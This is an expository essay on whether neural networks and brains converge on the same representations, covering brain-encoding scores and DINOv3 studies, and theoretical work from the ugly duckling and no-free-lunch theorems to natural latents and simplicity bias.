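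A network then processes the same pictures. Let each row of $X$ hold its activity for one picture, and each row of $Y$ the brain's responses to that picture. Researchers look for a linear map $W$ that predicts the second from the first by minimizing

$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, because a map with thousands of free weights could otherwise fit the noise. The researchers then use the map to predict responses to pictures they left out of the fit. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses.

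Because the test pictures are new, features unrelated to the brain score about zero on average, however wide the network is. Noise limits how high a model can score. If only a quarter of the variation in a voxel's response depends on the picture, even a perfect model will score $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$.

The score also measures prediction in only one direction, from the network to the brain. Suppose five of a network's 1,000 features determine everything a brain region does. The map can use those five alone, and the network gets the highest possible score even if the brain has nothing like the other 995.

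### Training, size and images in DINOv3

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight networks from scratch to separate the effects of size, training and type of image. All eight are versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from images without labels. They compared the networks with fMRI data from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, and with MEG data from four people who saw 22,500 photographs of objects.

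In the largest network, which has seven billion parameters, the average encoding score across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a voxel's response, but the average includes regions far from the visual cortex, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value 2% of the way through training, after about 800 million images.

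The order of the layers also came to match the brain during training. Early layers best predicted the primary visual cortex (V1) and the earliest MEG responses, while late layers best predicted prefrontal regions and later responses. The correlation between a layer's position and the time at which it predicted best was 0.96. The correlation between a region's distance from V1 and the position of the layer that best predicted it was weaker, at 0.38. Both correlations were negative before training, so a sequence of layers alone does not produce this order.

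Regions near V1 reached half of their final score sooner than prefrontal regions. Regions that took longer also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and to have less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85). Raugel and colleagues suggest that the training of such networks may resemble the development of the cortex. But they compared only 15 regions. These properties also tend to change together from sensory to frontal areas, so the correlations are not independent evidence.

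Larger networks scored slightly higher:

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fifty-fold increase in size added 0.011, much less than the 0.06 that training added to the largest network. But the two sets of scores are probably not directly comparable, because if they were, the network with seven billion parameters would rank below the smallest one.

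To test the effect of the training images, the researchers trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each. The first learned from human-centred photographs, mostly from the web, the second from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. Training raised the scores of all three, which suggests that some useful features are common to very different images. The network trained on human-centred photographs scored highest, even in V1.

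The advantage of the network trained on ordinary photographs is hard to interpret because the people in the scanners also viewed ordinary photographs. That network was therefore the only one tested on the kind of image it was trained on. Raugel and colleagues suggest recording people's responses to other kinds of image.

All eight networks are vision transformers with the same objective, so the experiment does not test the effect of changing the architecture or the objective. A later version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), adds seven existing models, including two convolutional networks. After training, these models had scores similar to DINOv3's. Their untrained versions scored lower and differed more from one another.

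### Does architecture matter?

Large comparisons of trained networks generally find that architecture makes little difference to how well they match the brain. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021) compared 72 models with 16 regions of the human visual system. Leaving out convolution had very little effect on the scores, but changing the training task had a clear effect. In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues published comparisons of many more models, matched so that they differed mainly in one respect. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that vastly different architectures again matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of training images had the most consistent effect.

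In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared dozens of untrained networks with recordings of brain activity from monkeys and humans. Some wide convolutional networks came "strikingly close" to classic pretrained ones in matching the recordings, according to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. These networks pooled their features over increasingly large areas of the image while increasing the number of features. Similar changes helped transformers and fully connected networks much less.

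In such a comparison, the network is untrained, but the linear map is still fitted to brain data. A random convolutional layer with thousands of filters responds to many different local patterns, and fitting the map can select those that help predict brain activity. Kazemian and colleagues therefore showed that convolution produces good features for predicting cortical activity, but not that an untrained network organizes these features as the cortex does.

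*Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* reports that convolutional networks with random weights predict responses well only in early visual areas. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary algorithm to search for convolutional architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the selected architectures matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did. However, they were selected for that match, so their design already contained information about the brain.

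Researchers disagree about whether training improves a network's match with V1 at all. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) used 720 images and fMRI from three people, and compared the similarities between images instead of fitting a linear map. One pass through the training data reduced the match with V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the learning rule. Backpropagation caused the largest drop, while two rules that rely on locally available signals, which makes them more plausible for real neurons, caused drops about half as large. The match with an area that responds to whole objects increased slightly.

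An untrained network's advantage over a trained one can come partly from the size of the images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one on images 224 pixels wide. The trained network was trained on images 32 pixels wide, and at that size the two scored practically the same, at 0.045 and 0.046. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that supervised training helps modestly, but that handcrafted filters for orientation and scale predict V1 substantially better than the learned models do.

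Differences in the amount of training may explain most of the conflicting findings about architecture. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf examined more than 600 models and eight sets of brain recordings in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. According to EPFL's summary of the study, architectures differ sharply when data and computation are limited, and the gaps shrink as both increase. This fits the results of Kazemian and colleagues for networks with little or no training and those of Conwell and colleagues for networks with much more. Convolution gives a network some brain-like features from the start, and other architectures can acquire comparable ones from enough images. But the gaps might also shrink because the encoding score cannot distinguish between good models.

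### Features shared by networks and brains

If brains and networks converge because of a common cause, the features that networks share with one another should also be the ones they share with brains. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by choosing sentences and pictures that artificial networks represented either similarly or differently. The networks matched human brain responses better on the items they represented similarly.

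In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data to find those the networks shared. The dimensions that recurred across networks were the most similar to human fMRI responses, and reducing each network to fewer than ten of them hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

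Bonner worked on both this study, which finds that the brain-like features do not depend on a network's design, and the study of untrained convolutional networks. The two studies are compatible if training can lead to the same features from several starting points. However, the small number of dimensions may result from how similarity is measured. Similarity scores depend mostly on the features with the most variance, and *Representation biases* warns that this can distort comparisons with brains. If a score hardly changes when most of a network's features are removed, it may be insensitive to those features.

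*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* extends the test to macaques. It describes how each of 162 vision models grouped 22,248 photographs, using 50 dimensions per model. The more often a model's dimensions recurred in other models, the better that model predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that responds to objects. The correlation was 0.74.

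The result for human judgments was similar. When people chose the odd one out of three pictures, the more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of their choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The researchers suggest that the visual world may shape both the networks and biological vision.

Two of their other results point towards human influence. Further training to match human similarity judgments made the dimensions of eight out of nine models more universal. Human judgments can therefore push networks towards the shared dimensions, and ordinary labels and captions might do the same. They also compared 25 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same indoor photographs, but for different tasks. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and a network that removed noise from images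 had the least widely shared. The objective therefore has some effect, even if no single design choice explains the overall pattern.

### Grid cells and the choice of target

In one case from navigation research, the designers' choices determined whether a brain-like code appeared. Each grid cell, found in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals, fires when the animal passes through any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice. In 2018 and 2019, several groups reported similar lattices in networks trained to track position from speed and direction. These results made it look as though evolution and gradient descent had found the same solution to the same problem.

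Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this interpretation in 2022. They trained thousands of networks and found that most learned the task but few developed lattices. The result depended heavily on how the network had to report its position. Networks trained to output plain coordinates did not develop lattices. Lattices appeared when the targets were the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location, provided that each cell's peak had a ring of suppression around it.

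A short calculation shows why the ring matters. Suppose the target is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ minus a wider one of width $s\sigma$. The strength of waves with frequency $k$ in this target is

$$P(k)=e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-s^2\sigma^2k^2/2}.$$

A single bell curve has only the first term, which is largest at $k=0$, so no particular wavelength stands out. Subtracting the second term removes the constant part and moves the peak to

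$$k^\star=\frac{2}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln s}{s^2-1}}.$$

For $s=2$, the favoured wavelength $2\pi/k^\star$ is about $6.5\sigma$. A designer who sets $\sigma$ to 12 centimetres therefore favours waves about 78 centimetres long, and three such waves at angles of 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal lattice. As with the months of the year, symmetry leads to waves, and the details of the target determine which are strongest.

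Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built one of the original models, replied that their theory already predicted when lattices would appear. It requires the target to have a preferred wavelength and the units' activity to stay non-negative. They argued that many of the failures came from settings where the theory predicts no lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that real place cells lack the ring of suppression and that modellers chose such targets because they gave the desired result.

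On either account, tracking position isn't enough to produce grid cells. Researchers disagree about whether the extra conditions hold in the brain or whether modellers chose them with grid cells in mind. If modellers report mainly the settings that produced grid cells, published results will make networks seem to converge on the brain's code more readily than they do.

### How a high score can mislead

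Linear maps are flexible, which may be why so many models do equally well. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, found good matches for nine architectures, but only after both of those steps. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with fMRI from ten people who watched more than 1,000 short videos. With a linear map, the best models predicted a person's responses as well as another person's brain did, or better. Scores at that level can't be used to tell which model is more like a brain.

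Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each brain region predicts some regions of other people's brains well and others badly, and this profile is similar across people. A model layer that resembles V1 should have V1's profile. If it predicts late visual areas just as well as V1, it probably contains a broad mixture of features. Every model matched these profiles less closely than people's brains matched each other, including the video models that scored highest on the ordinary test.

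Networks can also reach similar scores with different internal arrangements. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data can have drastically different layer layouts. Many models also lost their layer-by-layer match with the brain as their size increased, but DINOv3's match tended to improve.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions do not show that a network and a brain use the same features. Suppose a brain region responds only to shape and a network represents only texture. If shape and texture have a correlation of 0.8 across a set of photographs, the network can predict the region's responses with an encoding score as high as 0.8, although the two systems share no features. The score would fall to zero on pictures that combine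 shapes and textures at random. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that deliberately separate such features.

Results with unusual images support their concern. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI data. Some networks fully captured the brain's early representations of real objects, but none fully captured the later ones. For artificial objects, none fully captured either.

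Model metamers are a more extreme test of whether people and a network ignore the same differences. To make one, researchers start from noise and adjust it until a layer of the network responds just as it does to a real picture or sound. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should still recognize the result. Feather and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that metamers from late layers were often unrecognizable. Standard brain scores did little to distinguish models whose metamers people could recognize from models whose metamers they could not.

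Tal Golan and colleagues defended these models against Bowers's group, arguing that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of current networks does not refute the whole approach. Metamers become easier to recognize after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* finds that this training also improves the match with V1 and its neighbour V2.

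*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports that models with more effective dimensions tend to predict brain responses better, but that the number of effective dimensions does not account for the differences between models.

Despite these objections, encoding scores show that information about a brain region's responses can be read linearly from the network, which is how Raugel and colleagues define representation. The scores are weaker evidence that the brain and the network compute in the same way. Höfling and colleagues suggest that moderate scores may mostly reflect general features of natural images, while brains and networks still solve particular tasks differently.

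### How independent are brains and networks?

Even a perfect match between a network and the brain would be less surprising if the network's design came partly from the brain. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) points out that early convolutional networks such as the Neocognitron and LeNet took inspiration from the brain. Their designers borrowed the idea of small filters followed by pooling from studies of cells in the visual cortex. Untrained convolutional networks therefore match the brain partly because their architecture is a simplified copy of it.

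Convolutional networks copy the visual cortex inexactly, however, because they use identical weights at every position, which xcorr describes as a crude approximation of the cortex. The success of this part of the design is also informative, since many other borrowed ideas might not have worked as well. More importantly, vision transformers do not copy the visual cortex in this way, yet after enough training they predict its activity about as well as convolutional networks do.

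But transformers learn from photographs that people took, usually with the camera upright and the subject near the middle, and often from human labels too. Researchers usually test brains and networks on pictures of everyday objects. Engineers also mostly build and keep networks that do things people want, so the models in these comparisons are not a random sample.

DINOv3 addresses part of this objection because it learns without labels, and training it on satellite and cell images also improved its match with the brain. Dittrich and Kinne add that evolution and gradient descent work so differently that shared images alone may not explain the agreement. They propose keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying the changes used in training, such as changes of viewpoint and lighting. If their theory is right, networks trained with the changes an animal normally encounters should match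 that animal's brain better than other networks do, even after accounting for task accuracy.

### Other species

Comparisons with other animals can remove some human influences. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found that language models predict responses to pictures in the visual cortex of both humans and monkeys. Monkeys have no language, so the match in monkeys can't result from language shaping the visual cortex, as some researchers had suggested for humans. More likely, written descriptions and visual responses both depend on what is in the picture. The match therefore supports the idea of shared structure, although the language models still learned from text written by people.

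*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, Tsimane people from Bolivia, and adults and children in the United States. The participants had to match pictures by meaning, by regularity of shape or by the relations between parts. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both networks and monkeys diverged from those of human adults. Architecture, size, training and the use of language affected how closely a network's choices resembled people's.

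Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that differences in representation between species are systematic rather than signs of imperfect learning. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. On this view, two systems represent things alike to the extent that their senses, goals, surroundings and resources overlap, so a bee given a larger brain and more experience would still not develop human representations.

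Macaques are a limited test of this idea because they and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor. Their eyes and brains also have similar limits, and both species need to recognize objects from a distance. An octopus or a squid would be a more independent test because its camera eyes evolved separately from ours. If the features that recur across networks also predicted such an animal's responses to natural scenes, common ancestry would be a much less likely explanation. The animal would have to watch scenes from its own surroundings, and the networks would have to be trained on images that people had not selected.

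## Whether world structure and inductive bias can be told apart

If an octopus's responses to natural scenes matched the features that recur across networks, a sceptic could still attribute the match to something the octopus and the networks share. Limited capacity, for example, forces both to compress what they see. The same objection would apply to a learner even less like the networks, because every learner needs some inductive bias. Some people conclude that nobody can separate the world's contribution from the learner's. Others have looked for conditions on the world alone that would make any capable learner form the same representations.

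### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that, if every property counts equally, two swans have no more in common with each other than either has with a duckling. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Take an adult swan A, a young swan B and a duckling C. A predicate divides them into those that satisfy it and those that don't. If two predicates pick out the same birds, count them as one. Each bird can be in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates:

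| Birds that satisfy the predicate | A and B share it | A and C share it | B and C share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | |
| A | | | |
| B | | | |
| C | | | |
| A, B | yes | | |
| A, C | | yes | |
| B, C | | | yes |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |

Each pair of the three birds shares exactly two predicates. In general, with $n$ objects, a predicate that two of them share must include both and can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$, so every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ predicates. The number of predicates on which two objects differ is also the same for every pair. By this count, the adult swan is as similar to the duckling as to the young swan.

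Even if we count only basic properties, similarity depends on which properties we treat as basic. Suppose they are "white" and "long-necked". The adult swan is both, the young swan is only long-necked, and the duckling is neither, so the adult swan and the duckling are the least alike. Now replace "white" with "matched", which is true of a bird that is either both white and long-necked or neither. The adult swan and the duckling are matched and the young swan is not. "Long-necked" and "matched" carry the same information about these birds as the original pair, but now the young swan and the duckling are the least alike. "Matched" sounds contrived, but someone who grew up with it could define "white" as "matched if and only if long-necked".

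Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) groups the theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not favour either word.

Philosophers have tried to avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying that every predicate corresponds to a real property. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that this often fails. David Armstrong's theory, for example, admits no negative or "either-or" properties, but Blumson argues that it implies each thing has at most one property, so no two things resemble each other at all. Blumson instead proposes keeping all the properties and weighting them by how natural or important they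 are.

The dispute is then about the weights. Weights based on naturalness would reflect a fact about the world, while weights based on importance could depend on the learner's purposes. A network's similarity table already weights features unequally, since features with more variance count for more in the inner products. The theorem proves that similarity requires unequal weights, but not where they come from.

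### No free lunch

A related theorem concerns prediction. In a yes-or-no problem with eight possible inputs, a learner is shown the correct answers for six. Four functions fit these answers, one for each way of answering the remaining two inputs. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right for one of these functions, one right for two of them, and none right for the last. Its accuracy on the unseen inputs, averaged over the four functions, is 50%.

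The same argument works for any learner and any number of inputs. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible problem is equally likely. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from its training. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the algorithm with the worst result works just as well as choosing the one with the best.

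Wolpert does not believe that all problems are equally likely, and uses that assumption only as a mathematical tool. The underlying formula is more general. In simplified form, a learner's expected performance is

$$\sum_f a(f)\,P(f),$$

where $f$ runs over all possible problems, $a(f)$ is how well the learner does on problem $f$, and $P(f)$ is how likely the world is to present it. The numbers $a(f)$ describe only the learner, and $P(f)$ only the world. Success depends on how well the two lists match, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it comes from $a$ and how much from $P$.

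However, the formula describes performance, and learners can converge without performing well. Two copies of the same learner would make much the same guesses in a world without regularities, although both would do no better than chance. Agreement without accuracy is therefore evidence of a shared bias, but agreement is harder to interpret when the learners are also accurate, because their bias must then at least partly suit the world.

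### Hidden variables that the data leave open

A disentangled representation gives each independent factor behind the data its own coordinate. For pictures of a ball, one coordinate might encode its size and another its brightness. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that a learner can't determine from unlabeled observations alone which factors are the real ones.

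Let the size $z_1$ and the brightness $z_2$ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Define

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A description of the picture-making process in terms of $u$ and $v$ predicts the same pictures as one in terms of size and brightness. But changing the size alone changes both $u$ and $v$. A learner that sees only pictures has no evidence favoring one description over the other, however many pictures it gets.

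The proof covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. The factors need not be normally distributed, because one can convert them into variables that are, mix those, and convert them back. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that depend on one another.

This example is not a problem for comparing networks by CKA, because replacing $(z_1,z_2)$ with $(u,v)$ only rotates and reflects the space, which preserves the similarities between points. Other replacements do change these similarities. For instance, rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the distribution the same but twists straight lines through the centre into spirals.

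Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires both a learner biased toward particular solutions and data whose structure makes those solutions correct. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, and could not pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method.

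This result does not apply to the identifiability theorems for contrastive learning because they assume more, for example that the learner sees pairs of related observations. Video contains such pairs because the world changes gradually, but when the data are single photographs, engineers have to make the pairs themselves.

### A game with 36 pixels

These theorems cover all logically possible worlds. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis also argue that learners in one ordinary world will form the same concepts only if they have similar senses, constraints and goals. A learner with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form the concept "blue", even if it explores the same surroundings as one with a colour camera.

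A toy game illustrates the other two conditions. The board has six rows of six pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern. Player 1 scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.

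Player 1 can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels if it has plenty of memory. If it has little, it needs a shorter program, such as "make the top half black and the bottom half white", and so it forms the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Player 2 has the same senses and the same small memory, but it scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square, so it will form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead.

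One could defend the hypothesis by restricting it to learners with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. Critics answer that the restricted version comes close to saying that identical systems form identical concepts.

Defenders reply that a learner can avoid natural abstractions, but only by using vastly more computation or memory. A system could predict the path of a thrown ball by simulating every particle in it, or by memorizing an enormous number of throws, but using position and velocity takes far less of both. They also expect the natural abstractions in an environment to form a discrete set rather than a continuum. A weak or narrow agent may use only some of the set, and its senses and goals help determine which. Two agents might therefore have few concepts in common, but neither should have a concept halfway between two natural abstractions. This prediction of discreteness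 is useful because it could be false even if the agents' concepts overlap considerably.

Goals also matter less when agents have to interact. If both players use the same board, player 1 needs the concept of a rim to predict what player 2 will do.

### Convergence without natural concepts

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in May 2026, falls between these two positions. On this view, separately trained systems often arrive at the same concepts because they learn under similar pressures in similar environments. This does not imply that the concepts are features of the world that any mind would find.

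In convergent evolution, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs developed similar bodies because all three had to swim fast through water. But their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with a very different body. Concepts may likewise depend both on the environment and on something the learners happen to share.

Image classifiers usually agree with people about which photographs show an apple, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained classifiers that process several resolutions of an image at once and have to produce consistent answers. The changes that make these classifiers mislabel an image often make sense to people. For instance, changing a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and turns the white of the cloud into snow.

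The proponent of the hypothesis takes this as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on the design of the network. But the result is also compatible with those concepts being natural. Real objects look much the same at different resolutions, as a mountain does when one walks towards it. A network that works at a single resolution may have failed to learn this regularity.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about very different learners, because a concept that is merely convergent may not appear in a learner with a very different design. Some readers have questioned whether the hypotheses differ, based on cases like wings, which birds and bats both evolved because physics permits flight only under certain conditions. In such cases, the convergence and the physical constraint are parts of the same phenomenon.

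### Natural latents

To argue that a concept belongs to the world, one needs a definition that does not mention the learner. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose one. They consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$, which is something that a model uses to explain them. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
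- Redundancy means that $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. One can estimate it precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the particles in one portion gives almost no further information about a distant portion. Both conditions concern probabilities and make no reference to an architecture, an objective or an optimizer.

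Now suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latent variables. Suppose also that Bob's variable $\Lambda_B$ satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable $\Lambda_A$ is a natural latent, then one can calculate it from Bob's. By redundancy, there are functions with

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Once $\Lambda_B$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these last two are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$.

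Natural latents are also the only variables that guarantee Alice a translation from every variable Bob might use. Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part alone determines $\Lambda_A$, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, they can translate in both directions.

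The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals whether the first had more heads or tails, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

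However, one representation can be translated into another without the two being similar. For example, two cameras in distant parts of a town might both reveal the season but otherwise record unrelated things. Alice represents only the season, with variance 1. Bob represents the season in the same way, plus local events at the first camera, with variance 9. One can read the season perfectly from Bob's representation, but the CKA between the two representations is only $1/\sqrt{1^2+9^2}$, or about 0.11.

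The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already observe the same variables, make the same predictions about them and divide them into the same parts. It does not apply to an agent that lacks the relevant sense or has learned too little, so the critics are partly right about senses.

Not every environment contains a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the two parts are independent given that shared value. For example, two measurements that have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 are closely related but have no exact natural latent.

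The pixel game is a more extreme case. If each pixel starts out black or white at random, no part of the board carries information about another, so a natural latent has nothing to summarize. The game shows that goals can determine concepts in a world without this kind of structure, but it can't show what happens in a world that has it. A fairer version would usually give all the pixels in a column the same colour and hide half of the board, to test whether both players come to represent columns despite their different goals.

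Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that learners will use natural latents; the theorem does not show this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which makes it useful to a system that cannot rely on any single input. A narrow channel and a need for robustness are both properties of the learner, so this explanation of convergence depends on inductive bias, even though the definition of a natural latent does not.

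### Minimal models of an environment

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, reached a similar result for models of environments that respond to actions. A transducer has hidden states, and when it receives an action, it produces an output and moves to another state. Only the actions and outputs are observable, and their probabilities make up the transducer's behaviour.

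For example, a simple transducer outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the action is "continue", and the action "stay" freezes the sequence for a step. Two hidden states are enough to produce this behaviour. A redundant version with four states behaves identically, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state version. If all transducers with the same behaviour could be reduced to one smallest version, they would share a common structure.

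World structure and inductive bias can't be told apart in general. Cifuentes constructs a simple behaviour whose different implementations have no common reduced form, even allowing for substantial errors in the reduction. Two agents could therefore predict the same environment perfectly with hidden states that do not correspond to each other.

A common form does exist for two restricted kinds of transducer. In a linear transducer, the hidden state is a vector, and each step multiplies it by a matrix. The smallest linear transducer for a given behaviour is unique up to an invertible linear map. Cifuentes proves that this uniqueness is stable if the behaviour can be described in a finite number of dimensions. If two behaviours differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, a linear map takes the smallest transducer for one to the smallest for the other with an error of at most $2\Gamma\varepsilon$,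 where $\Gamma$ depends on the behaviour. Stability matters because real networks learn from slightly different data and never make exactly the same predictions.

In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what the past actions and outputs provide. This kind of transducer also has a unique smallest version, but it is less stable. For example, two environments might differ only after an event that happens once in a million steps. An ordinary distance would treat them as nearly identical, although their hidden states after the event can be completely different. Cifuentes obtains a stable result by using a distance that gives full weight to what follows every possible history, however unlikely.

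The result supports convergence only if networks contain transducers of the right kind. Earlier experiments found signs of predictive transducers inside transformers, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear ones. The transducers are guaranteed to share a linear form only if they are also minimal. A preference for compact models is an inductive bias, so the environment determines the structure here only for learners that compress. Even then, representations that agree up to a linear map may not have a high CKA score.

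### Biases that fit the world

If compression is a bias, the structure of the world may still make it a useful one. On this view, inductive bias and world structure are compatible explanations of similar representations, because the biases that survive are the ones that suit the world.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue this from physics. A black-and-white picture with 100 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, so an arbitrary rule for how likely each one is would need that many numbers. But the laws of physics usually involve only a few variables at a time, act between neighbours and are the same everywhere. Suppose the logarithm of the picture's probability has these properties too. For a grid of ten by ten pixels, the number of coefficients then falls quickly:

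| Assumption about the pictures | Numbers needed |
|---|---:|
| None | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| Pixels interact only in pairs | 5,051 |
| Only neighbouring pixels interact | 281 |
| The interactions are the same everywhere | 4 |

Neural networks are well suited to such rules. Four hidden units are enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes, so a small network can compute the products in these formulas. Small filters suit rules in which neighbours interact, and sharing filters across positions suits rules that are the same everywhere. Lin and colleagues conclude that networks work well for only a tiny fraction of possible datasets, but that the datasets people care about come from a very similar fraction.

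Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the argument more general in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all datasets are equally likely. If they were, almost none would have low Kolmogorov complexity. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Real datasets compress easily, so the theorem's assumption does not describe them.

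They then looked for a matching preference in networks. They arranged tables of data, for example on flight delays and clicks on advertisements, as images and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned solutions compact enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new data. Language models also assigned higher probability to simpler sequences of numbers, even when the models' parameters were random. The bias therefore extends well beyond the uses for which engineers designed these networks.

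Some earlier attempts to escape the no-free-lunch theorem appealed to short descriptions, and Wolpert criticized them for merely assuming that the world favours simple problems. Goldblum and colleagues improve on this by measuring how far real data can be compressed. But people collected those datasets, and they may prefer data in which they can see a pattern.

Description length also depends on the language, much as the similarity of the three birds depends on the vocabulary. Translating a description from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters for a dataset of a billion bits, but it may decide which of two small concepts is simpler.

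A preference for short descriptions can also lead a learner away from the world's real structure. Dittrich and Kinne call such results "compact fictions" and argue that a varied environment lengthens their descriptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut such as recognizing cows by the grass around them takes 10 bits to describe, plus 5 bits of corrections for every new setting in which it fails. A description of the cow itself takes 60 bits and works everywhere, so it becomes the shorter option once the shortcut fails in more than ten settings. The same bias therefore favours an accident of the data in a narrow environment and a lasting regularity in a varied one.

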